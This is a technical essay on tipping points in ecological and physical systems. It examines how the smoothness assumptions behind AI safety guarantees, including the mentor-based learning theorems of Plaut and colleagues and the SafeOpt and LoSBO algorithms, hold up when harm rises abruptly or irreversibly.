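# Tipping points in AI harm and the smoothness assumptions behind safety guarantees

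## Smooth risk, irreversible harm and tipping points

When risk changes gradually, a setting close to a safe one is nearly as safe. Engineers, doctors and regulators usually rely on this when they move from a tested load, dose or speed to an untested one nearby. The inference can be badly wrong near a tipping point, a threshold past which a small further change moves a system into a different lasting state.

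In artificial intelligence, some mathematical proofs that a learning system will avoid catastrophe assume that risk changes gradually. "Catastrophe" here means irreparable harm of any size, as defined in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024). Examples include a serious medical error and the crash of a single robotic vehicle.

### A limit on steepness

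Mathematicians make "gradually" precise with the Lipschitz condition. A function f satisfies it if there is some number L such that, for every pair of settings x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|.

The output changes by at most L times the change in the input, where L is the steepness bound. A larger L allows faster change.

Suppose the setting is a dial running from 0 to 1, f is the probability of harm, and L = 2. Moving the dial by 0.1 then changes the risk by at most 0.2. If the risk measured at 0.4 is 0.01, the risk at 0.5 is at most 0.21. This is only an upper bound, and the true risk at 0.5 may well be lower than at 0.4. Smaller moves give tighter bounds. After a move of 0.01 from 0.4, the risk is at most 0.03.

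Now suppose the risk is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. Between 0.499 and 0.5 the risk changes by 1 while the dial moves by 0.001, so L must be at least 1,000. Between 0.499999 and 0.5 the risk still changes by 1, so L must be at least a million. The required L keeps growing without limit as the lower setting gets closer to 0.5, so no finite L works for a step.

A very steep slope does have a finite Lipschitz constant. If a straight rise from 0 to 1 between 0.499 and 0.5 replaces the step, L = 1,000 is enough. Any theorem that needs only some finite L therefore applies to the slope, but this helps little in practice. An operator who wants the risk to rise by no more than 0.01 can move the dial by at most 0.00001, and someone who tests the dial at intervals of 0.01 cannot tell the slope from the step.

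### A lake with two states

Steps of this kind occur in real systems, and the usual example is a shallow lake that receives farm runoff and sewage. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how such a lake turns from clear to murky. While nutrients are scarce, plants cover the bottom and keep the water clear. They take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, hold the sediment down, and shelter algae-eating water fleas from fish. Clear water in turn lets light reach the plants. A loop like this, in which the effect of a change acts back on its cause, is called a feedback.

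The nutrient level is the control parameter, the slowly changing condition that pushes the system towards a threshold. For a long time, rising nutrients make little visible difference. Then the water becomes too dark for the plants, which die and no longer keep it clear. Fish now eat the exposed water fleas and churn up mud while they feed, which darkens the water further and keeps new plants from growing. This feedback makes the murky state as stable as the clear one was.

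Scheffer and colleagues reduced the mechanism to one equation for an unwanted quantity x, which can stand for the murkiness of the water:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ).

Here a is the inflow of nutrients, b the rate at which they leave the water, and r the strength of recycling within the lake. Recycling switches on when the murkiness x is near h, and p sets how sharply. With b, r and h set to 1 and p set to 8, x rises gradually to about 0.77 as a increases slowly from zero to 0.66. The clear state then disappears, and x climbs to about 1.64. Lowering a to 0.65 does not restore the clear state, because the murky state lasts until a falls below 0.39. Between 0.39 and 0.66 the lake has two stable states, and which one it occupies depends on its history. The need to push a condition back well beyond the original threshold before the old state returns is called hysteresis.

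With r doubled to 2, the clear state disappears at about 0.59 and the return threshold drops to −0.48. A lake cannot receive a negative amount of nutrients, so cutting the inflow will never clear this one. Another intervention may still work. In whole-lake experiments that Scheffer and colleagues cite, a drastic temporary removal of fish restored clear water where nutrient levels were not too high.

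*Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, by Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, gives measured thresholds for Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. The lake's underwater plants disappeared in the late 1960s at phosphorus concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre and came back only below 0.10. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus inflow by roughly two thirds. The algae thinned out promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream kept the sediment in suspension. Clear water returned to the whole lake around 1996, after intensive fishing had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

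Researchers disagree about how many lakes behave like this. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked for two distinct states in the algae levels of 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found no sign of them. In the 99 lakes with five years of data, average nutrient levels accounted for over 80 percent of the variation in algae, and the relationship was close to linear. This is strong evidence against two stable states of algae as a general rule. It is weaker evidence against the Lake Veluwe example, where algae also fell with phosphorus but the plants and water clarity lagged behind.

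Newer evidence on plants points the other way. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating water depth to predict the threshold of collapse and recovery*, identified separate thresholds for the loss and return of plants in nine lakes in Yunnan, China. But the two thresholds appeared only when they combined murkiness or transparency with water depth, and they inferred both thresholds from a single season's survey, without watching any lake collapse and recover. Lakes are still a sound illustration of how tipping works, but they are poor evidence that it is common.

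### Abrupt, irreversible, unexpected, large

*Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) gives the everyday meaning of a tipping point as a "sudden, large and irreversible" change in response to a small change. People often assume it is also unexpected. Each of these four properties can occur without the others.

A change can be abrupt without being harmful or irreversible. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith, 2026) describes experiments on a metre-long duct containing an electrically heated grid. Under the right conditions, heat and sound reinforce each other and the duct starts to roar, with pressure fluctuations jumping from 4 to 300 pascals. The experimenters caused the jump deliberately, it harmed nobody, and lowering the voltage far enough makes the duct quiet again.

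A burning candle shrinks irreversibly, but the change is slow, predictable and trivial. A kitchen clock that has drifted ten minutes over a year may surprise its owner, though the drift was gradual, small and easily corrected. The loss of summer sea ice in the Arctic is large, but Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) note in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the ice area declines in proportion to the warming influence and that the loss seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. They contrast it with the loss of the great ice sheets, which is irreversible and enormous but not abrupt on any human timescale.

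Kopp and colleagues conclude that the term "tipping point" confuses more than it explains. Others have kept the term and loosened its definition. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) requires change that becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold, but explicitly allows that change to be gradual or reversible. Börner and Dijkstra, in *To tip or not to tip*, argue that abruptness and irreversibility are neither necessary nor sufficient for a tipping point. For example, a system with no threshold will change abruptly if its input does. They require a lasting shift that is out of proportion to its cause and driven by a self-amplifying feedback.

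Safety guarantees should treat abruptness and irreversibility separately, however "tipping point" is defined. An abrupt change in risk breaks the Lipschitz condition. Irreversibility makes a harm catastrophic, but the risk of such a harm may still rise smoothly, as the risk of an irreparable accident may rise with speed. An abrupt change that is easy to reverse is a minor problem, and people can often learn from it. The hard case is a change that is both abrupt and irreversible, because a setting close to the tested one may be far worse and the harm cannot be undone.

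### How a system tips

A system's state is like a ball resting in a valley, with another valley beyond a ridge. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the bottom. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways the ball can end up on the far side of the ridge and shows that each is sufficient alone. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list that includes a fourth way, an outside shock.

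The lake tips by bifurcation, a change in which stable states exist. As nutrients accumulate, the valley grows shallower until, at the threshold, it vanishes and the ball rolls away, though it may roll slowly. Hastings and colleagues point out that an ecosystem past its threshold can sometimes be saved if people reverse the condition quickly enough, and give coral reefs as an example.

Random disturbances can tip a system without any change in conditions. The valley stays the same, but sooner or later an unlucky run of small pushes carries the ball over the ridge. When the disturbances are weak, the average wait grows exponentially with the height of the ridge, so a system may look permanently safe for a very long time and then tip even though nobody has changed its settings. Because the old valley still exists, random pushes may also carry the ball back.

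A condition can also change too fast for the system to follow. Ashwin and colleagues worked through the simplest case, in which the valley floor moves at speed v, the ball approaches the floor at a rate k times its distance from it, and the ridge is a distance R from the floor. The ball ends up trailing the floor by v/k, and it tips if v/k exceeds R. If k = 0.5 per day and R = 1.5, a floor that moves 0.5 a day leaves the ball 1 behind, which is safe. If the floor moves 1 a day, the ball would trail by 2, so it crosses the ridge before falling that far behind. The floor passes through the same positions in both cases, and a stable state exists at every one of them.

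The remaining way to tip a system is a single large shock. Hastings and colleagues cite the asteroid or comet that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and caused a mass extinction. They add that several shocks, each too weak to tip a system alone, can tip it together if they arrive faster than the system recovers.

In a controlled experiment, Sreelatha and colleagues raised the voltage on the heated tube very slowly, and it began to roar at 2.26 volts. When they lowered the voltage very slowly, the roar stopped at 2.08 volts. They then brought the tube to 2.16 volts, between the two thresholds. It stayed quiet in all ten trials when they ramped the voltage slowly, but roared in all ten when they jumped from 0.50 to 2.16 volts within 0.3 milliseconds.

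Both runs ended at the same voltage, so no function of voltage alone, smooth or not, can describe whether the tube is safe. Including the speed of approach in the setting fixes the description, but then the two runs are no longer close together, and testing one gives little information about the other. Warning signs also differ by route. One such sign is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears some kinds of threshold. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) associates it with bifurcations but not with the other three routes.

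### When one error is final

Someone who does not know where a threshold lies could try different settings and see what happens. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees do roughly this, and the standard measure of their success is the average loss from their mistakes. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so by the usual standard it is learning well, but its mistakes keep accumulating. If any mistake is irreparable, a good average over the remaining decisions does not make up for it.

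Plaut and colleagues identify the assumption that hides this problem. In the standard model of online learning, where a system learns while it acts, actions have no permanent effect on the world. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, allows lasting effects, but its guarantees typically assume that either every effect is reversible or someone resets the environment after each attempt. These conditions can be met in a game or a simulator, but not in a hospital ward.

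A cautious learner also needs information about which actions are dangerous. If it learns only from its own attempts, it cannot tell whether an untried action leads to "paradise or disaster" or has little effect, and the attempt to find out may be its last. It has to learn about dangerous actions without taking them. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the system ask a supervisor, the mentor, what to do and apply the answer to similar situations, assuming that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

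## How a guarantee against catastrophe relies on smooth risk

The proofs by Plaut and colleagues show how much of their guarantee depends on applying the mentor's answers to similar situations.

### Survival as a product

In the model, an agent (the learning system) works for T rounds. In each round it meets a situation x, described by n numbers, and either takes an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y in situation x avoids catastrophe in that round, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has a high average payoff, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

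Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, with both facing the same situations. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent survives with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The second condition rules out an agent that stays safe by asking every time.

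The agent never observes a payoff, which is realistic because people see whether an accident happened but not how probable it was. Everything the agent learns comes from the mentor's answers, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A mentor who runs a one-in-a-million risk each round has a 37 percent chance of surviving a million rounds, and an agent with zero regret has no better chance.

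### When an old answer still applies

Suppose the mentor has shown the agent what to do in situation x′, and the agent now faces a similar situation x. Local generalization is the assumption that some number L exists such that, for every pair of situations,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between x and x′. The left side compares the mentor's action for x with the mentor's action for x′ when both are taken in x.

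The Lipschitz condition instead compares one action in two situations. Plaut and colleagues show that if the mentor always takes the safest action and the payoff of every action satisfies a Lipschitz condition with bound L, local generalization holds with bound 2L. The payoff of the borrowed action m(x′) differs between x and x′ by at most L times the distance between them. At x′, m(x′) is at least as safe as m(x), because the mentor chose it there. The payoff of m(x) also differs between the two situations by at most L times that distance. At x, the borrowed action is therefore at most 2L times the distance worse than the mentor's choice.

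The paper proves that the Lipschitz condition implies local generalization, although one sentence states the implication in reverse. The reverse is false, as an example with a cliff will show below, so the guarantee applies more widely than it first appears to.

### Copy when close, ask when far

The designer gives the agent a class of policies, which must include the mentor's policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. For a machine with one gauge, the class might contain every policy of the form "carry on until the reading reaches a limit, then stop", one for each possible limit.

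1. It keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list that approximates the class. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. In the other rounds it draws a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes which action that policy proposes.
3. It searches its stored answers for the nearest situation in which the mentor took this same action.
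4. If that situation is farther away than a distance r, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weighting scheme is a variant of Hedge, a standard method in online learning. It limits the number of mistakes, meaning rounds in which the proposed action differs from the mentor's. The distance check limits the cost of each mistake. Whenever the agent acts without asking, the mentor has taken the same action within a distance r, so by local generalization the agent's payoff is at most L · r below the mentor's. Together these give

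regret ≤ L · r · (number of mistakes).

The proof uses smoothness only in the factor L · r. Without smoothness, the agent would still make few mistakes, but any one of them could be catastrophic.

Plaut and colleagues set r to T^(−2/(2n+1)), so the agent makes roughly T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes. With one feature (n = 1), and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 10 mistakes in 1,000 rounds. Each adds at most 0.01 L to the risk, for a total of at most 0.1 L. In a million rounds it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 L, for a total of at most 0.01 L. The total falls because the risk added by each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows.

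### What the guarantee costs when risk is steep

Theorem 5.2 is the main result. For two possible actions, it bounds the expected regret, up to a constant and logarithmic factors, by

(d · L / σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)).

The number d is the VC dimension of the policy class, a measure of how rich the class is. It is the largest number of situations to which the class can assign every combination of the two actions. The class of stopping rules has d = 1, because no rule of this form stops at a low reading and continues at a higher one. The number σ measures how freely an adversary can choose the situations. The adversary picks a probability distribution in each round, but cannot give any region more than 1/σ times the probability it would have if all situations were equally likely. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can make a region up to 100 times as likely.

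The theorem also covers an adversary with no such limit. In that case, σ drops out of the bound and d becomes the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of richness. This version excludes some very simple classes, such as the stopping rules, which have infinite Littlestone dimension when the gauge is continuous.

The regret bound is proportional to L and inversely proportional to T^(1/(2n+1)), so it falls slowly as T grows. If L is ten times larger, T must be 10^(2n+1) times larger to keep the bound the same. The table gives this factor for several values of n, along with the share of a million rounds in which the agent asks for help. Both columns leave out constants and logarithms.

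| Features (n) | Extra rounds needed if L is ten times larger | Share of a million rounds spent asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times as many | 10 percent |
| 2 | 100,000 times as many | 25 percent |
| 10 | 10²¹ times as many | 72 percent |

Nobody can get these extra rounds by waiting, because T is the planned length of the deployment and an agent set up for a longer deployment uses a smaller r from the start. If the length is fixed, the designer can instead shrink r so that the agent asks more often, which is much less demanding. With one feature, dividing r by about 3.2 offsets a tenfold increase in L and multiplies the number of questions by at most about 3.2. But the designer has to know that L is larger, and an agent that already asks in most rounds can't ask much more often.

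A second algorithm in the same paper gives the trade-off with explicit constants. It handles any sequence of situations described by one feature, provided the mentor's action changes at only a few points. The algorithm divides the feature's range into intervals of length 1/g, asks the mentor once in each interval and copies the answer within it. After T/g rounds in an interval, it splits the interval in half and asks again. If the mentor's policy has at most K stretches with a constant action, the regret is at most 2LKT/g², and the number of questions is at most g times the width of the range, plus 4g.

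With a gauge running from 0 to 1, a mentor with one stopping point (K = 2), a million rounds and g = 50,000, the agent asks at most 250,000 questions and its regret is at most 0.0016 L. This regret bound is 1.6 percent if L = 10 and 16 percent if L = 100. If L = 1,000, the bound is 1.6, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 16 percent for L = 1,000 would require g of about 158,000 and up to 790,000 questions.

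Neither algorithm requires L as an input, unlike several methods that use it to calculate how far they can safely step. But an operator who does not know L cannot tell whether the regret bound is 1.6 percent or too loose to be useful.

### Smooth risk with too many switches

Local generalization alone is not enough. Theorem 4.1 shows that if the share of rounds spent asking falls to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would almost certainly have avoided. This holds even if the situations are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows L and all the situations in advance.

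The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many equal sections, and a coin toss in each decides which of two actions is right. The right action has payoff 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section but dips slightly in the middle, with slope L. Risk is therefore smooth everywhere, yet an answer in one section gives no information about the next. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

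Suppose L = 1, T is 100 million, and the agent asks 10,000 questions. Following the proof, we choose a million sections. At least 99 percent of them contain no question, and in those the agent is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most one in two million, and one in four million on average. Over about 50 million wrong actions, the agent's chance of survival falls to about four in a million, while the mentor is certain to survive.

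The proof uses more sections than there are questions but fewer than there are rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, the dips would be so shallow that even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with a probability of at least about e^(−L/2), or 61 percent for L = 1. The agent could learn the right action in every section if there were only as many sections as questions.

The agent fails here because of the complexity of the mentor's policy, which may switch actions hundreds of thousands of times. The number of possible switches grows with T, so no finite d covers every case. Theorem 5.2 therefore requires a policy class of limited complexity as well as local generalization.

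### A simple policy with fatal mistakes

Theorem E.3 drops the assumption of local generalization but keeps the mentor's policy simple. The mentor takes action 1 inside a single interval and action 0 everywhere else, and the situations are again uniformly random. This class of policies has d = 2 and is easy to learn in ordinary online learning. But if every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the worst-case regret of any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds again approaches 1.

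The proof places the interval in one of many equal sections, and the agent doesn't know which. With the same numbers as before, an agent that asks 10,000 questions has at most a 1 percent chance of finding the right section among a million, while about 100 of the 100 million situations fall inside it. If the agent plays action 0 in every section it hasn't asked about, it makes a fatal mistake when a situation from the right section arrives. If it tries action 1 in one of the sections it hasn't asked about, it has almost certainly picked a wrong one, which is also fatal, so catastrophe is about 99 percent likely either way.

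Hedge still keeps the number of mistakes low in this example, but even one is too many. Some assumption has to limit either the harm from a mistake or the agent's uncertainty about where the interval lies. Plaut and colleagues mention Bayesian inference as a possible alternative, but avoid it because the calculations are often intractable.

### A cliff with a safety margin

Theorem E.3 does not imply that every sudden jump in harm destroys the guarantee, because local generalization concerns only actions that the mentor takes nearby.

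Suppose a vehicle is approaching a cliff at position c and can either go on or stop. Stopping is safe everywhere. Going on is safe before c and fatal from c onwards, so its payoff drops from 1 to 0 at c and no Lipschitz condition holds. The mentor goes on until a position b before c, and stops from there onwards.

Borrowing an answer does harm in only one case, when the vehicle is at or beyond c and copies "go on" from a position before b. Those two positions are more than c − b apart. The payoff differs by 1, so local generalization holds with

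L = 1/(c − b).

If the mentor stops 0.1 before the cliff, L = 10. If the mentor stops 0.01 before it, L = 100. With no safety margin, b equals c, and a position just past the cliff, where the borrowed action is fatal, can be arbitrarily close to one just before it, so no finite L works.

With a margin, the algorithm does better than its general bound. The agent can go on without asking only if it is within r of a position where the mentor went on, and all of those positions lie before b. If r is no larger than the margin, c − b, the agent always stops in time and the risk from the cliff is zero. With one feature and r = T^(−2/3), r is small enough for a margin of 0.01 if the deployment lasts at least 1,000 rounds, and for a margin of 0.001 if it lasts at least about 32,000.

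L thus depends on the mentor's caution as well as on the shape of the harm. This is reassuring for hazards whose thresholds people know, but much less so for those with unknown thresholds. A mentor who doesn't know about the cliff keeps going at every position. Every borrowed answer then equals the mentor's own, so local generalization holds for any L, however small, and the agent follows the mentor over the edge with zero regret. A lake manager who has never seen a lake turn murky may be in a similar situation.

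### Can a better description remove the jump?

Plaut and colleagues address cases in which local generalization seems to fail. The n numbers that describe a situation can be any features, and the algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest relevant stored situation, not the features themselves or L. They conclude that it is enough for *some* set of features to satisfy the assumption, even if nobody knows which.

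Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the smoothness assumption with spots on an X-ray. A 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, size alone would be a poor description of a spot, and a better description would place the two far apart.

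A suitable description exists for any pattern of harm. We can construct one by adding a feature to the original ones that equals 0 where the mentor takes one action and 1 where the mentor takes the other. Situations that call for different actions are then at least 1 apart, and payoffs never differ by more than 1, so local generalization holds with L = 1. This works even for the hidden interval in Theorem E.3. But to measure the distance from a new situation to a stored one, the agent would need to know what the mentor would do in the new situation, which is what it is trying to find out.

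A good description therefore helps only if the agent's detector of unfamiliar situations measures distance in it. In the X-ray example, the detector must register 3.1 millimetres as unfamiliar when the agent has seen only 3 millimetres, and a detector that does this reliably already contains the threshold. A cautious detector could instead treat every small difference as unfamiliar. That would protect the agent without any knowledge of the threshold, but it amounts to using a very small r and asking very often.

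*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* defends the assumption by arguing that detecting unfamiliar situations is easier than constructing a complete description. This is plausible where dangerous situations look different from safe ones. The paper acknowledges that its algorithm requires perfect distances, comparable to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that building such a detector "remains a major open problem".

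An experiment with a simple video game shows how a detector can miss the one feature that matters. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent kept running to the right and often jumped over the coin. The researchers used a second agent, trained on the new levels, as a mentor. They compared several rules for when the first agent should ask the mentor for help, testing each rule on 1,000 levels.

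Asking for help improved the results under every rule. But the rules based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action mostly triggered at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Asking at random times did clearly better than these rules, and about as well as a standard anomaly detector applied to the game images or to the agent's internal features.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the new levels, which a real deployment would not allow. The rule that used the raw images triggered a request for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. The rule that used only the agent's internal features did so 6.1 percent of the time with the coin in view and 13.4 percent with it absent. Their explanation is that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. During training, the agent could succeed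 by running right without detecting the coin.

This evidence comes from one game and one training method, the mistakes were harmless, and none of the rules was the algorithm of Theorem 5.2. It still bears directly on the claim about features. The images contained the information needed to ask at the right moment, so a suitable description existed, but the agent's features lacked that information. They could also omit a threshold that never mattered in training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for learning when to hand control to an expert, in which the agent has no contact with the expert during training.

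### Actions that change what comes next

The original model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't penalize an agent for steering itself into a bad state, as long as the agent then acts as the mentor would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* fixes this by having the agent and the mentor start from the same state and run separately. If the mentor's first action leads to a permanently good state and the agent's leads to a permanently bad one, the agent's regret grows with every later round.

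Regret in this setting is the difference in total reward, and Theorem 10 bounds it by roughly L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where d and σ play much the same roles as before. Dividing by T shows that the loss per round approaches zero as T grows. If the agent had a fixed chance of falling into a permanently bad state early on, its expected loss would grow in proportion to T, so the bound implies that this chance must approach zero. Steepness adds more to the number of rounds needed here, since offsetting a tenfold increase in L takes 10^(2n+2) times as many rounds, or 10,000 times as many with one feature.

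The proof treats the probability of moving into any given set of states as a payoff. Because the agent never sees payoffs, it behaves the same whichever set is dangerous, so one bound covers every set. This requires a stronger form of local generalization, in which the mentor's action in any state and an action borrowed from a nearby state must lead to almost the same probabilities for the next state. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and knows the policy class.

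This stronger assumption applies to harmless differences as well as harmful ones. In the cliff example, going on and stopping immediately put the vehicle in different places. The probabilities for the next position therefore differ by a fixed amount on either side of b, where the mentor switches between them, however close the two situations are. If positions can be arbitrarily close together, no finite L works, with or without a safety margin, so Theorem 10 does not cover the simple cliff with a margin, which Theorem 5.2 handles easily. The assumption can hold if the two actions have nearly the same immediate effect at the switching point, or if states are always some minimum distance apart.

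### Abstaining when there is no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. In each round the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The paper assumes that committing is beneficial in one reference situation, that situations are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the reward for committing satisfies a Lipschitz condition.

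The algorithm abstains whenever a situation is farther than ln T from the reference situation. It divides the space within that distance into small cubes and tries committing in each. It permanently stops committing in a cube once the evidence shows that doing so causes harm, after allowing for noise and for variation within the cube. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret per round approaches zero.

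Here the Lipschitz condition makes it safe for the agent to experiment. In a deployment of a million rounds, ln T is about 13.8. If L = 2, the reward cannot fall by more than about 28 between the reference situation and the edge of the trusted region, which limits the damage from any single attempt. A sudden drop in reward inside the region would remove this limit, and without a mentor who would avoid the drop, the agent would discover it by experiencing it. The algorithm must also know L, unlike the methods with a mentor.

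Liaw and Plaut prove that this kind of caution is necessary but cannot always succeed. If the average distance of situations from the reference is infinite, an agent that commits in the first round however extreme the situation can have infinite expected regret. If every situation lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret approaches zero, because the agent cannot find out whether committing is good without risking a huge loss.

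The paper also points out a limit in how the model represents irreparable harm. Any particular loss, however large, becomes negligible on average if T is large enough, so no loss in the model is irreparable for every T. The paper suggests that future work might represent irreparable harms as states the agent can never escape.

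## How far one can safely step when steepness is only assumed

Unlike an agent that can ask a mentor, someone who has to find safe settings by trying them needs to know the steepness bound L, because L determines how far the next trial can safely be from the last one.

### The margin divided by the steepness

Suppose an engineer wants to run a motor faster without letting it get hotter than 100 °C. At 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) it runs at 80 °C, which leaves a safety margin m of 20 degrees. The engineer assumes that the temperature changes by at most L = 0.1 degrees per rpm. Raising the speed by s then adds at most L · s degrees, so the motor stays within its limit as long as L · s is no larger than m, or

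s ≤ m / L.

The engineer can therefore raise the speed by up to 20 / 0.1 = 200 rpm. The division converts the margin from degrees into a distance on the speed dial, the kind of margin used in the cliff example. If the thermometer can be wrong by up to E degrees, the engineer has to subtract E from the margin before dividing. With E = 4, the longest safe step is 16 / 0.1 = 160 rpm.

The engineer can repeat the calculation after every step. Suppose the thermometer is exact and the temperature really rises by only 0.05 degrees per rpm. The first step leads to 1,200 rpm and 90 °C. The remaining 10 degrees allow a second step of 100 rpm, and the next two steps are 50 and 25 rpm. The speed approaches 1,400 rpm, where the motor would reach 100 °C, but never passes it. Overestimating L slows the engineer down but doesn't damage the motor.

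If the temperature actually rises by 0.5 degrees per rpm, five times the assumed maximum, the same first step of 200 rpm adds 100 degrees and takes the motor to 180 °C. The longest safe step would have been 40 rpm. In general, if the true steepness is k times the assumed one, a full step can produce a change k times the margin. The mistake can't be detected from the reading of 80 °C at 1,000 rpm, because it is the same for both motors.

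A more careful engineer might take only a tenth of the permitted step. After an increase of 20 rpm, the steep motor would be 10 degrees hotter, although the assumed L allowed a rise of at most 2, and the engineer would notice the error at a harmless 90 °C. But this works only if the curve is about as steep near the tested speed as it is farther on. Measured slopes can show that L is at least a certain size, but not that it is no larger. If the motor's cooling fails at 1,150 rpm, measurements below that speed won't reveal the danger.

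### SafeOpt and the complexity it has to assume

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, automates this kind of search. It looks for the highest-scoring setting while trying never to test one that scores below a limit h. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists uses of SafeOpt and its variants in tuning controllers, robot learning and automated deep brain stimulation, where a single bad trial can wreck a machine or hurt a patient.

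The algorithm uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process. It takes the noisy scores so far and estimates the score of every setting, tested or not, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.

1. For every setting that it already counts as safe, the algorithm calculates a pessimistic score ℓ, the estimate minus β times the uncertainty.
2. It treats ℓ − h as the margin and adds every setting within a distance (ℓ − h)/L to the safe set.
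3. Within the safe set it picks out the settings that might have the best score and those that might help to enlarge the set. It tests the most uncertain of these.
4. It updates the model with the new score.

The second step applies the motor rule with a predicted margin instead of a measured one. If β is too small, the "pessimistic" score may be higher than the true score, making the predicted margin larger than the real one.

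A valid β requires an upper bound on the score function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm. Roughly, this norm measures how complicated the function is, given the model's assumption about how strongly the scores of neighbouring settings are correlated. A gentle curve has a smaller norm than one that wiggles sharply. Under the continuous models that engineers normally use, a function with a jump has no finite norm.

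Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of skipped this calculation and set β to a convenient constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the uncertainty band failed to contain the whole function for about 27 percent of the data sets on average, and the rate varied widely between functions.

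They then ran the search itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, giving SafeOpt either a constant β or an assumed norm. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their proposed replacement. The final score is the recommended setting's score as a share of the best possible score, both measured from the safety limit.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final score |
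|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The researchers had asked SafeOpt for a failure rate of at most 1 percent. With the norm set too low, an average of 0.859 percent of runs failed across a hundred functions, but more than 13 percent failed on the worst one. The 1 percent limit applies to each function separately, so a user with only one function can't rely on the average.

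Overestimating the norm doesn't solve the problem either. Assuming twice the true norm kept the algorithm safe by stopping two thirds of the runs before they began. Fiedler and colleagues also know of no way to derive a norm from what engineers usually know about a machine, so a user can hardly tell whether a guess is high enough to be safe.

### Relying on L alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, keeps the statistical model but doesn't use it to decide which settings are safe. A setting counts as safe if it lies within (y − E − h)/L of a tested one, where y is the measured score and E is the largest possible measurement error. This is the motor rule with the thermometer error included. If L and E are valid bounds, every trial is safe whatever the model predicts, so the user can adjust β freely to speed up the search. LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's guarantee of finding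 the best setting it can safely reach, but it did better than SafeOpt in the tests.

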